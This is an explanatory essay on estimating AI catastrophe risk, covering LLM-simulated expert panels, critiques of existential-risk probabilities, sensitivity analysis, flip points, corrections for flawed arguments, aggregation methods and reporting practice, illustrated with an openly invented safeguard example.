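If AI models could replace human panelists, an assessor could repeat the exercise whenever conditions changed. Lorenz and Fritz tested this with panels of five simulated experts, mainly using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Another model acted as mediator and summarised the answers between rounds.

Nobody knows the true probability of a catastrophe, so the researchers first tested the panels on a similar task whose answers they could check. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores. Across three benchmarks, the correlation between the two main models' estimates and the true scores was 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. The typical error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other scores. When the researchers removed the names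 of the systems and benchmarks, the estimates became little better than noise, so the panels had been using real information about the systems.

They then repeated three studies that had used human experts. One was about whether criminals with access to an AI could develop a piece of malware. Two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 points, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by 5.0.

Questions about quantities worked less well. The baseline in the ransomware study was 10 criminal groups each making 200 attempts a year, for a total of 2,000. The table shows the median answers for an AI that could do the hardest task.

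| Panel | Groups | Attempts per group | Attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

The panels named much the same obstacles, such as law enforcement, but gave very different estimates. Multiplying each panel's medians together gives results that differ nineteenfold between the two AI panels.

The AI panels also had trouble with long horizons. In a study of sea level rise from melting ice sheets, their estimates were generally closer to those of the human experts for earlier dates, and their medians for 2300 under high warming differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. This suggests that simulated experts are better suited to estimating current conditions than conditions in later decades. But they are easy to update. When the researchers gave GPT-5.1 newer measurements of the ice, its estimates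 fell by 11% to 28%.

One mistake in the ransomware study shows how much wording matters. The briefing said that 30% of victims paid and that those who did paid an average of $550,000. The question was meant to be about the average among victims who paid, but four of the five experts in each AI panel started from $165,000, the average across all victims, including those who paid nothing. The revision round made this worse in the Claude panel, where the only expert who had started from $550,000 saw that the others were lower and cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000. When the researchers reworded the question, all the experts started close to $550,000.

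Agreement within an AI panel is weak evidence that its answer is right. In the ransomware study, discussion reduced the average difference between simulated experts run on the same model from 2.4 points to 0.5, but the difference between the two models barely changed, from 4.8 to 4.4. The panelists' ranges contained the true benchmark score only 39% to 80% of the time. An assessor who uses such panels should run several models and report the answers given before discussion.

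### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on any probability of existential catastrophe from AI, however carefully it was elicited. They say a government must be able to justify costly restrictions to people who doubt the danger. A car insurer can justify its estimates with records of similar drivers, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Estimates of AI risk therefore rest on personal judgement, and the judgements of well-informed people in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of 100 or more.

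A good forecasting record is only weak evidence that someone can estimate very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. They calculate that showing the other forecaster was better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting.

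They still hold this view. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 repost, they write that the newer estimates are no more rigorous. They support forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises FRI's expert panel, but they object to treating a guess about extinction as if it came from a tested method.

The objection is strongest against a single all-things-considered number for a distant date and weaker against the cyber-risk models, because observers can check parts of them. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage doesn't rise, its makers know something is wrong. Murray and colleagues also argue that experts can use published numbers to find exactly where they disagree, which they can't do with words like "significant".

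One of the essay's readers replied that uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk is itself a forecast without a tested method behind it. They answer the general point by putting the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom, so they leave aside the possibility that the estimates are too low. That is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

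Clancy argues that the tournament's forecasts are the best anyone can feasibly produce, and that critics should explain why something else should be the default. This is persuasive when a decision can't wait, though the best available estimate may still be a bad one. Some decisions also don't need a precise estimate. A reader of Hanania's article thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction called for much the same response. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that would help across a range of possible risks, even if the danger turned out to be negligible.

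Another reader raised a problem that better forecasting would not fix. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and were certain that people would deflect it, the all-things-considered probability of disaster would be close to zero, but people would still need to act. It would make more sense to ask what would happen if nobody tried to deflect it. The reader doubted that anyone could ask this about AI, because companies make their products controllable as an ordinary part of making them useful, so there is no clear case of "no safety work" to compare against.

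That is a good argument for stating the conditions, but an assessor can still compare two specific policies. Experts could estimate the risk if companies continue their present safety work, and again if a particular law also takes effect. Both estimates would be uncertain, but the difference between them would help the government decide whether to adopt the law, which a single probability of doom does not.

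## Testing and reporting the time assumption

Assessors cannot be certain how long present conditions will last, even with records and expert judgment. They can find out how much this uncertainty matters through sensitivity analysis, which means changing an estimate's assumptions to see how much the result changes. Suppose the invented safeguard is down today, engineers expect to repair it in ten days, and the company will not accept a risk above 1% a year. The year's risk is about 0.34%, so the company would leave the system running.

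### One assumption at a time

The assessor first lists every assumption about time, including any that are implicit in the formula. The 0.34% figure depends on a one-year horizon, a company that always knows when its safeguard is down, and the five assumptions in the table. Each row changes one of those five to a less favourable value that a critic might reasonably defend, and leaves the others unchanged.

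| Assumption | Original value | Less favourable value | Year's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of today's failure | 10 days | 90 days | 0.71% |
| Share of time the safeguard is down afterwards | 10% | 20% | 0.52% |
| Hazard while it is down | 2% a year | 5% a year | 0.71% |
| Hazard while it works | 0.1% a year | 0.2% a year | 0.42% |
| Growth of both hazards | None | Doubling every six months | 0.68% |

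The figures are cumulative hazards, which are almost the same as probabilities when they are this small. None of the five changes raises the risk above 1%, and an assessor who stopped here would conclude that the decision was safe.

### Several assumptions together

Two changes together can push the risk above a limit that neither change would exceed alone. If today's failure lasts 90 days and the hazard during failures is 5%, the year's risk is 1.7%. This is higher than the 1.1% found by adding the two separate increases to the original estimate, because a longer failure adds more risk when each day of it is more dangerous. Of the ten possible pairs of changes in the table, five take the risk above 1%. All five changes together take it to 3.6%.

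That last figure is a worst case. It would be unlikely if the assumptions were independent, but often they are not. A company with too few engineers may be slow to repair both today's failure and later ones, so the assessor should change those assumptions together.

Trying every combination becomes impractical as the list grows. Variance-based methods instead give each assumption a probability distribution, draw thousands of combinations, and measure how much of the variance in the results comes from each assumption. For an assumption X and an estimated risk R, the basic measure is

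S = Var(E[R | X]) / Var(R)

E[R | X] is the average risk for a given value of X. S is therefore the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the assessor learned the true value of X.

If only the length of today's failure (10 or 90 days) and the hazard while the safeguard is down (2% or 5%) vary, and all four combinations are equally likely, each assumption accounts for a little over 45% of the variance and their interaction for the remaining 9%. The assessor would gain about equally from asking the engineers about the repair and from studying how dangerous a failure is, but asking the engineers is probably cheaper.

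The results depend on the ranges the assessor chose. An assessor who is sure that the repair will take between nine and eleven days will find that its length hardly affects the results. The measure also ranks assumptions by how much they spread the results, and this ranking may differ from one based on how likely they are to push the risk over the limit.

### A different structure

The formula itself may be wrong, and changing its inputs doesn't test that. In the formula, the safeguard returns to its old average of about 90 working days between ten-day failures after today's repair, however long that repair took. In a different model, a slow repair could count as evidence that later repairs will also be slow. If failures now last 30 days, with the same 90 days between them, the safeguard will be down a quarter of the time and the year's risk will be 0.69%. The original formula gives 0.43%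 for a single 30-day failure.

An analyst with a background in health economics tried this kind of change on an estimate of the risk of losing control of AI. The analyst started with a series of steps like Carlsmith's and took the probabilities from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. Multiplying the probabilities gave a 9.8% chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, but that calculation ignores when things happen. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if one came, between 2054 and 2057, and expected a way of making AI reliably safe in 2060. If those dates are treated as fixed, the solution always comes a few years too late to prevent a catastrophe.

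But about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution to come first. The analyst therefore used dates drawn from the survey to simulate a race between an AI catastrophe, a solution and other disasters thousands of times. The estimate fell by about a third, to 6.7%, although the probabilities of the steps had not changed. The estimate now also depended on when AI arrived. Moving that date from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because researchers had longer to find a solution.

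The lower figure is not clearly better. In some runs the AI catastrophe disappeared only because another disaster, such as a nuclear war, came first, which is not reassuring. The model also assumed that a solution would arrive all at once and remove the danger completely. The analyst acknowledged that Carlsmith's simpler structure avoids some of these problems. Still, the exercise shows that a timing assumption can change an estimate by a third even if it is not listed among the inputs.

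Another structural choice is whether to model catastrophe or survival as the outcome that requires a long chain of events. A respondent who gives 60% to every step will put the chance of catastrophe at 5% if catastrophe needs six steps, and at 95% if survival does. Careful respondents would adjust their answers to the chain they are given, but people who are unsure tend to give middling probabilities for either one. An assessor who relies on a chain of steps should therefore also build the opposite chain and check whether the two estimates agree.

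### Where the verdict flips

A decision-maker mainly needs to know which side of the limit the risk is on. The flip point is the value of an assumption at which the answer changes. If L is the yearly limit, a is the long-run average and h is the hazard while the safeguard is down, the flip point for the length of today's failure is

d = 365 × (L − a) / (h − a) = 365 × (1% − 0.29%) / (2% − 0.29%) = 152 days

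If today's failure lasts more than about 152 days, the year's risk exceeds the limit. The company therefore has to judge only whether the repair will take more or less than five months, which is much easier than predicting the exact date if the engineers estimate the repair time in days.

The flip point depends heavily on the hazard during a failure, which the assessor may know very little about. The table gives the average for values of that hazard from 0.5% to 5% a year.

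| Hazard while the safeguard is down | Long-run average | Year's risk with a ten-day failure | Flip point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.14% | 0.15% | Never |
| 1% | 0.19% | 0.21% | 365 days |
| 2% | 0.29% | 0.34% | 152 days |
| 3% | 0.39% | 0.46% | 85 days |
| 5% | 0.59% | 0.71% | 34 days |

If the hazard is below 1%, the risk stays within the limit even if a failure lasts all year. If the hazard is above 9.1%, the long-run average exceeds the limit, so the company should act however quickly it expects to make repairs. The choice between a current-state and a long-run estimate changes the verdict only between those two values, so an assessor who can show that the hazard lies outside that range doesn't need to choose between the estimates.

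The other assumptions have flip points too. With a ten-day failure today, the year's risk reaches 1% if the safeguard is down 46% of the time afterwards, or if both hazards double about every four months. Flip points also depend on the model's structure. If later failures last as long as today's, with 90 days between them, the flip point for failure length drops from 152 days to 55.

The assessor can then ask how likely the flip point is. If failures average ten days and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, only about one in four million will last more than 152 days. That figure would be unreliable after Anthropic's eleven-month failure, because the chance that the exponential model is wrong is much higher than one in four million.

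### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a correction for this problem. A calculated risk is really the risk on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that the long-run estimate is 0.29% if the argument for it is sound and 5% if it is not, and that there is a 10% chance of a flaw. The total is

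0.90 × 0.29% + 0.10 × 5% = 0.26% + 0.50% = 0.76%

About two thirds of the long-run risk estimate now comes from the possibility that the assessor has made a mistake. The same correction raises the current-state estimate only from 2% to 2.3%. The gap between the two estimates shrinks from sevenfold to threefold because both now include the same allowance for error.

The correction matters most for very low estimates. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is just over one in a million. A flaw in a middling estimate could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than reported, but almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher.

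To estimate the chance of a flaw, they divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For the safeguard, the theory is that catastrophes occur at a definite rate, the model is a ten-day failure followed by the average, and the calculations are the arithmetic. If the theory has a 98% chance of being adequate, the model has a 94% chance of being adequate given the theory, and the arithmetic has a 98% chance of being correct, then the whole argument has a 90% chance of being sound.

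Errors in published papers give a rough idea of how often arguments fail. One analysis that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so this range is a lower bound on the rate of serious errors. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though most came from rounding or copying. A 10% chance of a serious flaw does not seem excessive for an estimate of AI risk, which cannot be checked against a record of past catastrophes.

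### Where the 5% could come from

The risk if the argument is flawed is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what value to give it. They discuss a safety argument that put the risk of an American particle accelerator destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. The accelerator had run for five years before two researchers noticed that the argument relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so a flaw in a safety argument does not prove that there is danger.

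For the safeguard, the assessor could start with what the argument was meant to rule out. If the mistake was to expect a prompt repair, the fallback is the current-state estimate of 2%. If the assessor also misjudged the danger of a failure, the risk could be much higher. Suppose six in ten possible flaws would put the true risk at 1%, three in ten at 8% and one in ten at 20%. The average is 5%, and the rarest kind of flaw accounts for 40% of that average. Showing this breakdown lets a critic challenge a particular part of the estimate.

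The assessor could also ask what someone would have believed without seeing the argument. Expert forecasts are a possible source for that estimate, but the Forecasting Research Institute's latest panel put the risk from all AI below 0.1% a year until 2030. The 5% is invented, like the other hazards in the example, and a real assessor would have to defend any figure near it.

If nobody can defend a single value, flip points are again useful. With a 10% chance of a flaw, the total reaches the 1% limit when the risk given a flaw is 7.4%. If that risk stays at 5%, the total reaches the limit when the chance of a flaw is 15%. A company that is comfortable with 0.76% should explain why it is confident that both values are below these flip points.

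A second argument can reduce the allowance for error. If it also supports 0.29%, has a 10% chance of being flawed and is independent of the first, there is only a 1% chance that both are flawed, and the total drops to 0.34%. Two arguments that rely on the same company's failure log are not independent. If the second is flawed in half the cases where the first is, the total is 0.53%. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that a "red" team try to show that the danger is real while a "blue" team attempts an objective assessment. The model can also be checked against smaller, more common events. If the long-run estimate assumes 36 days of downtime a year and the safeguard has been down for 60 days by April, something is wrong with the model.

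### Combining models that disagree

An assessor who has tested several structures may need to combine the estimates into one number, and the averaging method alone can determine whether the company may continue. Suppose that two models are equally credible. In one, engineers repair the safeguard in ten days and the year's risk is 0.34%. In the other, the failure lasts all year and the risk is 2%. The arithmetic mean is 1.2%, which is over the limit. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.8%, which is under the limit. To calculate it, the assessor converts each probability P to odds, P/(1 − P), multiplies the two odds together, takes the square root and converts the result back to a probability.

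The analyst who modelled a race between catastrophe and a solution had earlier set off a dispute about this choice. The survey had 42 respondents, and multiplying the typical answer for each step gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. The analyst then drew the answer for each step from a randomly chosen respondent, multiplied these answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The arithmetic mean of the results was 9.65%, but the geometric mean of the odds was 1.6%. When steps are multiplied, one very low answer makes the result close to zero, even if the other answers are very high. The analyst concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

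Critics replied that if the 5,000 results represent worlds we might be living in, the laws of probability require the arithmetic mean. The analysis itself gave a 7.6% chance of a world in which the risk exceeded 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or 2.7%, so the total cannot be 1.6%. Likewise, a time-weighted geometric mean of the safeguard's two hazards would put its long-run average at 0.13% a year, less than the 0.20% that the failures alone contribute.

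The critics were right about decisions that depend on the overall chance of catastrophe. Other modellers later found that increasing the uncertainty in Carlsmith's steps cut the median result from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changed the mean, which gives the overall chance. When the steps are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, however uncertain each one is.

Geometric averaging is easier to justify when several people with similar information forecast the same event. Forecasters often use it to combine such forecasts because it stops one very high answer from dominating the result. But it is also sensitive to very low answers. When the analyst removed the most extreme answers, the geometric estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

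The analyst also argued that the spread of possible risks matters more than any average of them, and this point holds despite the criticism. If the safeguard will be back in either ten days or a year, the company should first find out which, since the two cases call for different responses. The 1.2% is the right figure only if the company has to decide before it finds out. But a spread of survey answers is useful in this way only if it reflects facts somebody could discover, and it may just reflect disagreement among the respondents.

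### What to report

Readers can repeat these tests only if the assessor has recorded the assumptions. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt methods from nuclear power and aerospace into a framework and workbook for AI. Their "uncertainty tracing" technique records the uncertainty at each step of an assessment, so that an auditor can follow how the assumptions combine. For each important link between an AI system and a harm, they ask assessors to give the method, the evidence (or lack of it) and the reasoning.

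They also recommend estimating in broad bands, such as powers of ten, when there are no good data. This avoids false precision, and in the safeguard example it puts the long-run estimate (between 0.1% and 1%) and the current-state estimate (between 1% and 10%) in different bands. Bands are less useful when the limit falls inside one. If the limit were 0.5%, a reader who knew only that the risk was between 0.1% and 1% could not tell whether the company had exceeded the limit.

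A report on the safeguard could take the following form. The whole example is invented, including the observation record and the monitoring details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and limit | Whether to keep the system running; 1% a year |
| Current-state estimate | 2% for the coming year, with the safeguard down throughout |
| Long-run estimate | 0.29% a year on average; 0.34% for a year that starts with a ten-day failure |
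| Horizon | Twelve months of use, counting harm that occurs later |
| Observation window | The past two years, with seven failures totalling 73 days; the longest lasted 21 days |
| Assumed persistence | Ten more days, according to the engineers |
| Detection limits | Monitoring covers customers but not contractors, and misses failures shorter than an hour |
| Flip point | 152 days, or 34 days if the hazard during failures is 5% |
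| Allowance for a flawed argument | A 10% chance of a flaw and a 5% risk if there is one, which raises the long-run average to 0.76% |
| Events that void the average | Today's failure passes 34 days; the company changes the model or the filter; someone finds a failure that monitoring missed; downtime over six months exceeds 20% |

The company uses a trigger of 34 days instead of 152 because it does not know the hazard during a failure, and the shorter period is safe for any hazard up to 5%. A named person needs to check for the events in the last row and be able to withdraw the estimate. Otherwise the average may stay in use long after the conditions behind it have changed.

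### Signs of a poor estimate

Some faults are visible without redoing the calculation:

- The assessor chose the observation window, or the weight for older data, after seeing which result each would give.
- The estimate covers less than the decision does. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that people who set out to argue that a system is safe may define a "convenient bounded context" narrower than its real use. A one-week horizon for a model that will run for years does the same thing with time.
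- The expected repair time comes from a plan, although a record of past repairs exists.
- A report of no failures does not say who was looking or what they could have missed.
- The sensitivity analysis changes assumptions only one at a time, or only within narrow ranges.
- The headline figure is a median or a geometric mean, and the arithmetic mean is missing.
- The estimate is extremely low and includes no allowance for a mistake in the argument.
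- The company switches between the two kinds of estimate. If it quoted the current-state figure of 0.1% whenever the safeguard worked and the long-run 0.29% whenever it was down, its published figures would average 0.12%, less than half the true long-run rate. Each figure would be correct by its own definition, so a reader would notice the problem only by comparing reports.
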